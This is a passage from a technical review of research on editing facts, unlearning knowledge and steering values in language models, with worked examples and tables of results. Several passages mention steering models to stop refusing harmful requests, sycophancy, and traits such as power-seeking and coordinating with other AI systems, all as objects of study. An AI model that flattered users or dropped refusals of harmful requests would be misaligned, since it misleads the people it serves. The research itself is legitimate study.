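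P(architect) = P(architect | architecture school) × P(architecture school) + P(architect | law school) × P(law school)

if those are the only two places where he might have studied. After the edit, let the model be 95 per cent sure of the architecture school, and let it believe that 2 per cent of law graduates become architects. If it also believes that 70 per cent of architecture graduates become architects, the answer is

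0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.666

If the model believes that only 30 per cent do, the answer is 0.286. Only one of the two models should conclude that "he is probably an architect", so a benchmark with a single correct answer would penalise a rational model.

The problem grows with the size of the change. If a model were edited to hold that the moon is made of cheese, it would be unclear whether the Apollo astronauts should now have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Nobody can list all the consequences of such an edit, let alone score a model on them. Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It was trained on the writing of many people and may express different people's beliefs in different contexts, so an edit might change its output in some contexts but not others.

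They responded by building a small test setting with known background beliefs. They generated sentences about real people and places in which some facts depended on others, such as occupation on education, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them. They fitted a separate statistical model to the same sentences to calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe after each edit. For edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the edited model gave the new answer to the edited question every time, and its accuracy on other subjects fell by at most one percentage point. It agreed with the ideal reasoner on the dependent questions 1 per cent of the time.

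Those edits were almost perfect by the usual measures of reliability and locality. However, the model was small, and its probabilities were incoherent even before the edits, since those for a statement and its negation did not add up to 1. Larger models might do better, and the standard for judging the edits depends on the choice of statistical model.

Slocum and colleagues' more practical reply is to let the editor decide. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might change length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. The editor chooses one and writes it into the description of the imagined world. This settles only the consequences the editor thinks of.

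A tester can also check whether the answers are consistent without deciding which of them are correct. If an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, the tester can accept answers that make both men American or both Canadian, but not one of each. Luo and colleagues measure inconsistency with a conflict rate, the share of questions on which a model supports statements that can't all be true. This rate doesn't show whether the model chose a sensible set of facts, but it does detect when a model has changed one answer and kept the ones that contradict it.

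Hase and colleagues cite Pinter and Elhadad, who argued in 2023 for avoiding the problem by keeping changeable facts in documents that the model looks up, instead of editing its weights. But the retrieved text can conflict with information already in its weights, as it did in the experiments with pictures.

### From facts to values

An edit that changes only the tested answers has changed neither a belief nor a value. Suppose an editor trains a model to stop praising weak essays, and the model passes every test in which a user asks for feedback. It might still rank the user's essay above a better one or write the user an inflated reference. A value's ripple effects include choices like these, where nobody mentions flattery. If the edit only suppressed the old tendency, an unusual prompt or a long chain of reasoning could bring it back.

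The consequences of changing a value are harder to specify than those of changing a fact. An editor can look up Prince's siblings in a database, but not how a less flattering model should write a reference, which depends on how much weight the model gives to kindness and honesty. The editor would have to describe the intended behaviour across many situations, much as Slocum and colleagues describe a world for each false fact. They tested only factual beliefs, and say that leaving out normative ones is a gap in their work.

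## Does unlearning damage knowledge related to its target?

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove knowledge without replacing it. A developer might use it when a person asks for their phone number to be deleted, or when a publisher objects that a model can recite its novels. The goal is to remove the target knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping everything else, called the retain set. Unlearning usually damages related knowledge too, and the damage tends to be worst for knowledge that the model represents most similarly to the target.

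The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition under which perfect unlearning is statistically indistinguishable from such retraining. Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every request, but the standard helps to separate entailed changes from collateral ones. A model that had never read about oaks would probably know less about acorns, so some loss of knowledge about acorns is entailed. Any loss beyond what retraining would have caused is collateral.

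### Two ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing each weight so that the text in the forget set becomes less likely. Used alone, it soon ruins the model, so developers combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. They minimise

loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

where the loss is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability, and λ sets how hard to push.

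Unlearning can damage other knowledge that depends on the same weights. An item's gradient lists how fast its loss changes with each weight. When the editor takes a small step along the forget item's gradient, the loss on any other item changes by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has three weights, the step size is 0.01, and λ is 1. The table shows how one step changes each loss, depending on what the retain set contains.

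| Item | Gradient | Retain set empty | Distant item in it | Near item in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be forgotten | (3, 4, 0) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Near | (4, 3, 0) | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| Distant | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Without protection, the near item is damaged almost as much as the target. Protecting the distant item does not help the near one. Protecting the near item preserves it, but the target's loss then rises 25 times more slowly. A retain set of general text can therefore leave closely related knowledge unprotected, but filling the set with such knowledge can stall the unlearning.

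The loss also has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when the model gives the correct word a probability of one half, 6.9 at one in a thousand, and keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. Plain gradient ascent can therefore push a probability far below what a model that never saw the fact would give. One remedy is weighted gradient ascent, one of three methods used in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026). This method multiplies each word's loss by a power of the probability the model gives that word, so the updates shrink as the model forgets.

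Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it trains the model to send activations for the forget set towards a fixed vector of random noise, u, and to keep those for the retain set where they were. If h is the activation at a chosen layer and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same input, the method minimises a weighted sum of

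‖h(forget) − u‖² and ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

The version that Wybitul and colleagues describe changes only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it. When the forbidden topic comes up, later layers receive noise and have little information for producing an answer.

RMU can damage related knowledge in the same way that editing a fact can. If a step moves the Eiffel Tower's value towards noise, the value for the Louvre, which has a similar key, moves part of the way too. The activation for the Louvre would become partly random, but the model wouldn't place the Louvre in another city. The second term in the objective prevents this damage only for inputs that resemble the retain set.

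### Near neighbours suffer most

Zhao and colleagues tested whether unlearning in image classifiers is harder when the activations for the pictures to be forgotten overlap with those for the pictures to be retained. They measured this entanglement by comparing the spread of activations within the forget and retain sets with the distance between the sets' averages. The score is high when the activations are widely spread and the averages are close together. The researchers sorted the training pictures by distance from the overall average activation and took forget sets of 3,000 pictures from different parts of the ranking. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the entanglement scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

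They scored each unlearned model against one retrained without the forget set:

score = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the difference between the two models' accuracy on that set. For example, gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.81. Every unlearning method did worse with high entanglement than with low. Methods that train the model to mislabel the pictures it should forget did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the model learns to label one picture of a cat as a truck, it will also label very similar pictures as trucks, including those it should still label correctly.

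However, the three forget sets contained different pictures, so they may have differed in other ways. The same paper finds that most methods also work less well on memorised examples, which the model classifies correctly only because they were in its training data.

Language models show a similar pattern, with more damage to knowledge closer to the target. *TOFU* (2024) uses questions about invented authors to test whether a model can forget some of them and remember the rest. It reports that when Llama 2 7B unlearned 5 per cent of the material by gradient ascent, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, even though the training included a retain term to preserve them. Its answers about real authors also got worse, but less so. The questions about invented authors resemble one another in format as well as subject, so the result doesn't show which kind of similarity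 matters.

### Are well-connected facts harder to forget?

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found signs that a fact with many links to other facts can be either harder or easier to unlearn, depending on the unlearning method. It might survive because the model has several ways to reach it, or be easy to destroy because unlearning the linked facts also damages it.

The study uses two networks of names, one built from the Harry Potter novels and one from Wikipedia articles on US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. Two names are linked if they appear together in the text. A prompt's score is the sum of the weights of the names it mentions. A central figure has a weight of 1, and any other name's weight is multiplied by 0.85 for each link between it and a central figure. A prompt that names one central character and someone two links away scores 1 + 0.85²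 ≈ 1.72.

Shah and colleagues then used two methods to make four language models, of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, unlearn each subject. The first, which Eldan and Russinovich devised to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, trains the model to continue prompts with generic text. The second is gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Shah and colleagues measured how well the score predicted whether the model correctly recalled the facts it was supposed to forget.

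| | Correlation between score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After training on generic text | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The correlation turned negative under gradient ascent for all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues argue that suppressing answers would weaken the correlation without reversing it, and they compare the reversal to catastrophic interference. If well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, each step to unlearn one of those others also damages them. The sharing that helped the model recall these facts would then concentrate the damage on them. On this view, training on generic text hides the answer but leaves the mechanism for recalling it mostly intact.

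This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the consistent sign of the correlations suggests. A correlation of −0.25 means that connectedness accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in recall. The links come from books and articles, and nobody checked whether linked names share weights in the models. Training on generic text also removed little in some cases, which could by itself explain why the positive correlation survived. It lowered the largest model's recall on the senators only from 55.5 to 50.6 per cent, while gradient ascent lowered it to 29.4 per cent.

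Shah and colleagues also reworded prompts to raise or lower their scores, and recall changed as they had predicted. But rewording a prompt changes the question, not how the model stores the answer. Also, before rewording, recall after gradient ascent was 13 per cent for the low-scoring prompts and 37 per cent for the high-scoring ones, the reverse of what a negative correlation would imply.

If the explanation is right, gradient ascent should also damage retained facts that share weights with the forget set, but this study measured recall only within the forget set. Methods that teach the model a substitute may do less damage beyond their target. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the forgetting produced by ReLearn mostly stayed within its target. The choice of substitute probably matters a lot, because the wrong labels that Zhao and colleagues tested were also substitutes, and the damage they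 caused spread badly.

### Damage to entities nobody asked to remove

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, come closer to measuring collateral damage directly by looking for overlap inside the model. They recorded the activations for the names of many entities and rescaled them to remove the directions that most names share, much as ROME's C⁻¹ does for keys. They counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine between their rescaled activations was at least 0.9 in at least one layer, whether or not the entities were related in meaning.

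They then removed some entities from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using either gradient ascent or a related method that treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid. Another model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1. Scores fell by an average of 0.331 for entities that overlapped with the removed ones but were not targeted, and by 0.082 for unrelated entities. When the researchers instead removed the same number of randomly chosen entities, scores for the overlapping entities fell by only 0.052.

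This is good evidence that damage follows overlap in activations even when the names look unrelated. However, the random control matched the number of entities removed but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so part of the difference could come from weaker forgetting.

Li and colleagues also tried to restore the damaged entities by training the model on them while still suppressing the removed ones. The scores below are for Llama, gradient ascent and general facts.

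| | Original | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping entities | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 |
| Removed entities | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| Unrelated entities | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.687 |

The repair restored most of the lost knowledge, but also nearly half of what the model was meant to forget. Some of this forgotten knowledge may have returned as part of a general recovery, since scores for unrelated entities also rose by about 0.10. However, scores for the removed entities rose about twice as much.

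### Forget first, repair the neighbours afterwards

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, build the distinction between near and distant knowledge into their method. In one set-up, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 20 broad classes, such as trees, must forget one narrower class, such as maples. The rest of that broad class, such as oaks and pines, is the adjacent part of the retain set, and everything else is the remote part.

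The first stage raises the loss on the forget set as far as possible while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original level. A penalty grows whenever the remote loss drifts from that level, so nobody has to choose a fixed trade-off in advance. This stage leaves out the adjacent examples because their gradients would conflict with the forgetting, as in the table of three weights. As a result, accuracy on the adjacent examples usually falls.

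The second stage is meant to restore performance on the adjacent examples. It takes the gradient that would improve this performance and removes the parts that would change the average loss on the forget set or the remote set. This standard technique, gradient projection, was not enough, because the model steadily regained its ability to recognise the forgotten pictures even though the average loss on the forget set stayed level.

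A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose four forgotten pictures each have a loss of 3 after the first stage, and the second stage changes the losses to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 11.7. The average is still 3, but the model now recognises three of the four. The model again recognises the pictures most like the adjacent ones, and higher losses on a few dissimilar pictures offset the improvement.

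Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in how the losses are distributed. They sort the losses before and after unlearning, pair them off in order, and take the root mean square of the differences, which is called the Wasserstein-2 distance. In the example, this distance is about 5 even though the average loss does not change. With this penalty, the method unlearned its targets more reliably than earlier methods and kept more accuracy on the retained examples, including the adjacent ones. The editor still has to know in advance which examples are adjacent. That is easy when classes come in a hierarchy, but the overlapping entities that Li and colleagues found would be hard to guess.

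Cheng and colleagues also want more forgetting than retraining without the target data would produce. A classifier trained on oaks and pines but no maples would probably still call a maple a tree, whereas they want the edited classifier to fail on maples. This goal suits removing offensive or biased content, but it makes damage to neighbouring classes harder to avoid. How separable two kinds of knowledge appear therefore depends partly on how much forgetting the editor demands.

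### Aiming at the right weights

If unlearning harms other knowledge because it changes shared weights, an editor might avoid the harm by changing only the weights that store the target. *CLUE* (2025) supports this idea: in tests on removing cybersecurity and biology knowledge, methods that first choose which neurons to change preserved more general ability, and more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, than methods that fine-tune the whole model. But the two groups of methods also use different training objectives, and changing fewer weights may do less harm regardless of which weights they are.

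In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control. They first trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the questions about invented authors that the models should still be able to answer after unlearning. They then trained the models on the remaining questions while allowing only a random 10 per cent of the MLP value vectors (the rows of the second MLP matrix) to change, so they knew which vectors the training had changed to add the new knowledge. Finally, they made the models unlearn it by changing either those same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

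Unlearning at the true location rather than a random one made no detectable difference. None of the 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, was close to statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). For example, with RMU on the Llama model, one measure was 0.502 for the true location and 0.506 for the random one. Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. Apparently many different sets of weights can cancel the same knowledge, which fits the earlier finding that a fact is not necessarily easiest to edit where tracing locates it.

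Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reached a more favourable conclusion by studying the stage at which a model recalls a fact. For questions about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer to find the layers where the sport first became readable. These "fact lookup" layers add the information to the activation, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. The researchers fine-tuned only the lookup layers and compared this with fine-tuning parts selected by causal tracing, random parts or the whole model.

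In most of their main tests, they replaced a fact instead of erasing it. When they changed the sport a model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. After edits guided by tracing, probes in early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. Editing the lookup layers also caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts, and its effects were harder to undo. Edits guided by tracing did no better than editing everything, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' doubts about existing ways to choose weights.

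Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built *LACUNA*, a testbed that helps to connect the two results. They taught models of 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people. They split the people into six groups, three forming the forget set and three the retain set, and let each group's details change only its own random 5 per cent of the weights. The two sets always covered different kinds of detail, such as email addresses and driving licences, because some unlearning methods had worked poorly when both sets contained the same kind. That poor performance is further evidence that similarity makes selective removal difficult.

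The testbed scores a method by the chance that it changes a weight from the storage area more than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than random. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while gradient ascent restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. A model edited with AlphaEdit to remove facts reproduced 63 per cent of the tokens it should have forgotten and only 59 per cent of those it should have kept.

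Yet SimNPO's poor targeting rarely affected the model's answers. In the smaller model, the restricted method kept every token of the retained answers for all four kinds of detail. SimNPO did the same for three, but kept 73 per cent for birth cities. The methods differed more in how durable the removal was. Removal of email addresses was most durable with the restricted method, but the two methods were about equally durable for numbers such as phone numbers.

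These studies measure different outcomes, so they disagree less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention in the model's answers, and on that measure LACUNA also finds only a modest advantage from editing the correct weights. Guo and colleagues found their clearest gains in whether a change carried over to new formats and lasted, and LACUNA's results partly match theirs.

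The studies also use "location" to mean different things. Lee and colleagues drew both of their regions at random from the whole model, so the wrong region probably contained about as many early-layer vectors as the right one. Their experiment compares two scattered sets of weights, so it provides little evidence on whether it helps to intervene early in recall, before later layers can use the fact. LACUNA never tests gradient ascent on an equally large but incorrect set of weights, so the restricted method may succeed partly because it changes fewer weights.

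Knowledge that a model appears to have lost can often be recovered. If a model fails on the forget set but still does well on the retain set, this may show only that its answers can be separated, not the knowledge behind them. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that the weights should be checked as well as the behaviour.

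### Similar data or an entangled model?

In each of the studies offered as evidence that damage follows similarity, something other than the model's own entanglement could have affected the result. Zhao and colleagues compared different forget sets, Shah and colleagues compared different facts and two algorithms, and Li and colleagues compared different entities. The localisation studies varied which weights an algorithm could change. Pictures that lie close to others may also be more typical, for example, and facts with many links may appear more often in the training data.

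Even Li and colleagues, who measured overlap inside the models, didn't control it. To isolate the effect of overlap, Wybitul and colleagues later trained versions of one model that separated the same two bodies of knowledge to different degrees, then unlearned the same data from each with the same algorithm.

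## Does steering one value move the others?

Steering one value usually moves others. When researchers steer a model towards achievement, for example, its answers also tend to favour power. This could be collateral damage, like the lost knowledge in the unlearning experiments. It could also be because the model has learned that people who care about achievement often care about power.

### How to make and test a value vector

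Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turn questions from the World Values Survey into scenarios with two options. The survey asks people in many countries about religion, authority, trust and similar subjects. In one scenario, a company wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers run the model on each scenario twice, once followed by the more secular option and once by the more traditional one. The average difference between the two activations is the steering vector, and adding it to the model's activations pushes the model towards secular answers. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

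To find side effects, researchers steer a model towards one value and test all the others. Dang and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options, because models often refuse to give an opinion when asked directly. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions, such as whether David should help a friend move house or go away for the weekend with his partner. Another model judges whether the answer favours the value being tested, and an answer that weighs both sides doesn't count as favouring it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a questionnaire from psychology and dilemmas in which two values conflict.

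### Side effects on morals and manners

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets to look for side effects of steering across nine areas of behaviour. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests, to make fewer false claims or to show less demographic bias, and tried five steering methods for each target. They measured side effects on moral judgement and political views, but never steered either directly.

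They score each intervention in two ways:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average squared change in the scores for everything else)

Raising a target score from 0.6 to 0.8 has an effectiveness of 0.5 because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. If the other scores change by +0.1, −0.1 and 0, the entanglement is 0.08, even though the changes average to zero. Entanglement measures how much the other scores move, whether they improve or worsen.

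Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2 per cent whatever the target. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, and in normative judgement, which covers morality and politics. Both exceeded 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 per cent in the other two models. In the worst cases, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76 per cent, and suppressing refusal lowered the score for commonsense morality by 26 per cent. These results may understate the effect on reasoning, because the standard procedure discarded any setting that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

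The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text shifted Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering Llama against unsupported claims also reduced contradictions of the supplied text with one method, but increased them with CAA. A method without side effects in one model may therefore have them in another.

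Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause but say they have not tested it. Some of the effects could equally come from functional coupling. For instance, a model that no longer tends to refuse harmful requests may also be less inclined to disagree with users, which would make it more sycophantic even if its directions for refusal and sycophancy were cleanly separated.

### Leakage among ten values

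Yang and colleagues did steer values directly. They used ten from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Yang and colleagues speak of "value leakage" when steering towards one value raises another, and measure it as

leakage from i to j = rise in j when steering i / rise in j when steering j

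If steering towards achievement raises power by 12 points, and steering towards power raises it by 30, the leakage is 0.4. Decreases count as zero, so an intervention that made a model much less benevolent would not get a worse score for it.

They measured leakage in Llama-3-8B with ConVA, an earlier method that trains a linear probe for each value and adds the probe's direction to the activations. Leakage averaged 0.673 over all 90 ordered pairs of values, which means that steering one value raised another, on average, about two-thirds as much as steering the second value directly. Steering towards achievement raised power and stimulation, along with some values from other parts of the circle.

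Their own method, NeVA, also trains a probe but uses it to choose which hidden units to edit. In the middle layers, it selects the roughly 3 per cent of MLP units whose output vectors point most strongly along or against the probe's direction. NeVA multiplies a selected unit's activity by 0.1 if the unit's current contribution opposes the value, and typically by 1.9 if it favours the value. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this edit barely affects inputs on which the selected units are inactive.

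NeVA reduced the average leakage to 0.402, and most of the remaining leakage was between values in the same part of the circle. Like ConVA, it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, only from 65.7 to 64.1 per cent. Editing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect on the target values, so the choice of units matters.

NeVA also steers more strongly than ConVA, which increases the denominator of the leakage ratio and may exaggerate the fall in leakage. The unedited model favoured achievement in 6 per cent of its answers, compared with 28 per cent under ConVA and 52 per cent under NeVA. An accidental rise of 10 points in achievement would therefore count as a leakage of 10/22 = 0.45 for ConVA but 10/46 = 0.22 for NeVA. The more local pattern of leakage is better evidence that NeVA is more selective, because a larger denominator alone would not obviously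 produce it.

### Two cultural axes that move together

Dang and colleagues steered three small models along two axes that summarise differences between countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience, abortion and national pride. The other runs from survival to self-expression and covers security, trust, political action and attitudes to homosexuality. They wrote 600 scenarios with a language model's help, used half to make the steering vectors and tested the models on the rest.

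They divided the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one. A ratio of 0 would mean fully independent control, and 1 would mean equal movement along both axes. They also combined steering with a prompt that described a typical person from one of four countries.

| Model | Vector alone | Vector and country prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
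| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Steering along either axis moved the models along both, and the two paths nearly overlapped. The coupling also varied by subject. In Llama, with the vector alone, the ratio was 0.52 for legal scenarios and 0.81 for workplace ones. Stronger steering didn't separate the axes, because the models stopped moving beyond a certain strength.

### Is the leakage an accurate picture of people?

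In the survey, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries, so Dang and colleagues suggest that the coupling in the models reflects the correlation between countries' values. If so, a model that becomes both more secular and more favourable to self-expression is following a pattern it learned from human writing, and some of the measured leakage isn't a fault in the steering.

The correlation is probably too weak to explain all of it. If both axes are measured in standard deviations, a country one unit further along the first axis is, on average, 0.474 units further along the second. The models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units. This comparison is rough because the models' ratios use scales based on the survey's answers instead of standard deviations, and count movement in either direction. But the near-overlap of the two paths also suggests more than a moderate correlation. With a ratio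 of 0.474 for each axis, the paths would be about 39 degrees apart on a plot with equal units, compared with 16 degrees for a ratio of 0.75.

The coupling may come partly from the example scenarios. Abortion belongs to one axis and homosexuality to the other, but a scenario about either can easily bring in religion, so the two vectors could overlap even if the model represents the underlying values separately. Dang and colleagues also found the coupling when they used prompts instead of vectors, but this is a weak control. Asking the model to answer as someone from Denmark should move both axes, because Denmark has its own position on each.

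Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, come closer to testing whether side effects follow the structure of human values. They made steering vectors for 20 values on Schwartz's circle and compared the angles between them with those the theory predicts. The predicted cosine is 0.95 for neighbouring values, which are 18 degrees apart, and −1 for opposite values. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the rank correlation between predicted and actual similarities was 0.46 for CAA and 0.51 for a version that uses sparse autoencoders. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, these correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33.

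They then steered towards each value and measured all the others. To isolate the relationship between two values, they subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each tested value. Methods whose vectors followed the circle also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Methods that optimised a vector directly for the desired answers controlled the target value about as well, but their vectors showed no significant match with the circle and their side effects followed it much less. Two vectors for the same value can therefore have different side effects, which depend on the vector as well as the model.

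These results show that side effects can resemble the structure of human values, but not why. The resemblance could come from correlations the model learned between values, or from training examples that express several values at once. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on examples that mostly had a single value label, the correlations were lower, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained.

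To tell whether leakage between values comes from a learned correlation or from shared storage, researchers would need to control what the model learns. They could train three copies of a model on stories about two unrelated values. In the first copy's stories, people who hold one value would usually hold the other. In the second copy's, the values would vary independently, and in the third's, people would rarely hold both. The researchers would then steer one value in each copy, using examples that keep the other constant. Leakage that reversed direction between the first and third copies would come from the learned correlation. Leakage that remained in the second copy would point to shared storage, and it should shrink in wider models, which have more room to store the values in separate directions.

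None of the four studies did this, because they all steered models whose original training data the researchers didn't control. Hahm and colleagues' experiment on invented characters showed that a learned association between two behaviours is enough to cause leakage, but it didn't show how much of the leakage between ordinary values comes from such associations.

Even if the model has learned the correlation accurately, a change on one axis does not necessarily require a change on the other. A correlation of 0.474 means that a country's position on one axis accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation on the other. A developer adapting a model for a country that is secular but puts security first would need to move the axes separately, so the usual shift on the second axis would be an unwanted side effect.

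### Why steering can miss its own target

Side effects are harder to interpret when the main effect is inconsistent, as it often is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested CAA on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. It measured how closely the activation difference within each pair of examples matched the direction of the steering vector. For behaviours with a closer match, steering had a stronger effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

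Two small sets of differences show why agreement matters:

- (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1)
- (4, 3), (4, −3) and (−2, 0)

Both sets of differences average to (2, 0), so they give the same steering vector. In the first set, every difference has a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 with that vector. In the second, the last difference points in exactly the opposite direction, so adding the vector would probably push that input away from the target.

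Using more examples doesn't solve this. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. Writing the prompts differently produced vectors in different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The problem therefore seems to lie in how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may approximate badly.

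The same study found that steering works better when the positive and negative examples are well separated along the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results on more recent models agree with this, even after allowing for differences between datasets and layers. An editor can use these measures to reject a poor vector before deploying it, but not to predict its effect on a particular input, because they describe a whole dataset.

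*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tries to explain why the same vector works on one input and fails on another. Let d be the change in activation that would make one particular output express the target concept. A steering vector averaged over other inputs can be split into two parts:

v = part along d + part perpendicular to d

The part along d moves the output towards the concept. The perpendicular part adds a mixture of the target and other concepts, and this mixture can help or hinder depending on what the input already contains. In the paper's picture, d is the axis of a cylinder, and the perpendicular part points towards a helpful or an unhelpful sector around it. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same d, so you can't tell from d alone which sectors are helpful.

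The paper tested this on 100 concepts. Shrinking the perpendicular part meant that the target concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. In Gemma-2B, inputs with similar values of d did not need similar amounts of steering (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but it would also happen if the similarity of d were too crude a measure.

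Unreliable steering also makes side effects harder to detect. If a vector raises respect for authority on half of the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average change is zero, so a test that reports only averages would show no leakage.

### Steering several values at once

If steering one value moves another, someone editing a model might try to push the second one back. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steering a model toward less sycophancy and more warmth. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer on sycophancy tests and the warm answer on warmth tests.

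| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, vectors added | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, their method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Simply adding the two vectors restored little of the lost warmth. The researchers' method restored nearly half, but the model was still less warm than before, even though the method steered it towards warmth. Very few of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, so steering may have pushed the model towards a combination that its activations rarely represent.

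The method makes three changes to ordinary steering. It finds the range of strengths over which each vector works. It then moves each activation to a chosen position along the vector instead of pushing every activation by the same amount. Finally, it changes the coordinate system so that each trait has its own coordinate and setting one trait no longer undoes another.

Most of the benefit seems to come from setting the position. The researchers measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of another. For strongly overlapping pairs, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, this variation averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the full method. Without the change of coordinates, the variation was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set second, an average of 0.67. The new coordinates therefore made the order irrelevant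 but did not reduce the overall interference. The full method also cut the variation from 0.57 to 0.22 for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors were already almost perpendicular.

The algebra helps explain this. The new coordinates measure each trait separately, much as Smolensky's duals do, but changing one still moves the activation along the original steering vector. If the direction that later layers use for warmth overlaps with the sycophancy vector, reducing sycophancy will still reduce warmth.

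*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making every pair of personality trait vectors perpendicular reduced the overlap between traits but made steering much weaker. It therefore separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, on the grounds that the shared part carries necessary meaning. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) had more success by training the vectors one after another, which greatly reduced their correlations and kept the text coherent at higher steering strengths.

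Overlapping vectors don't always cause serious interference. When *PERSONA* (2026) made a model more nervous using a vector that had a 0.6 correlation with the carelessness vector, carelessness changed less than nervousness did. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits at the highest steering strength and found that both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and the two interfered destructively in 40. Destructive interference never occurred when the model naturally expressed one of the traits. Choosing a different layer may not help, because *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another.

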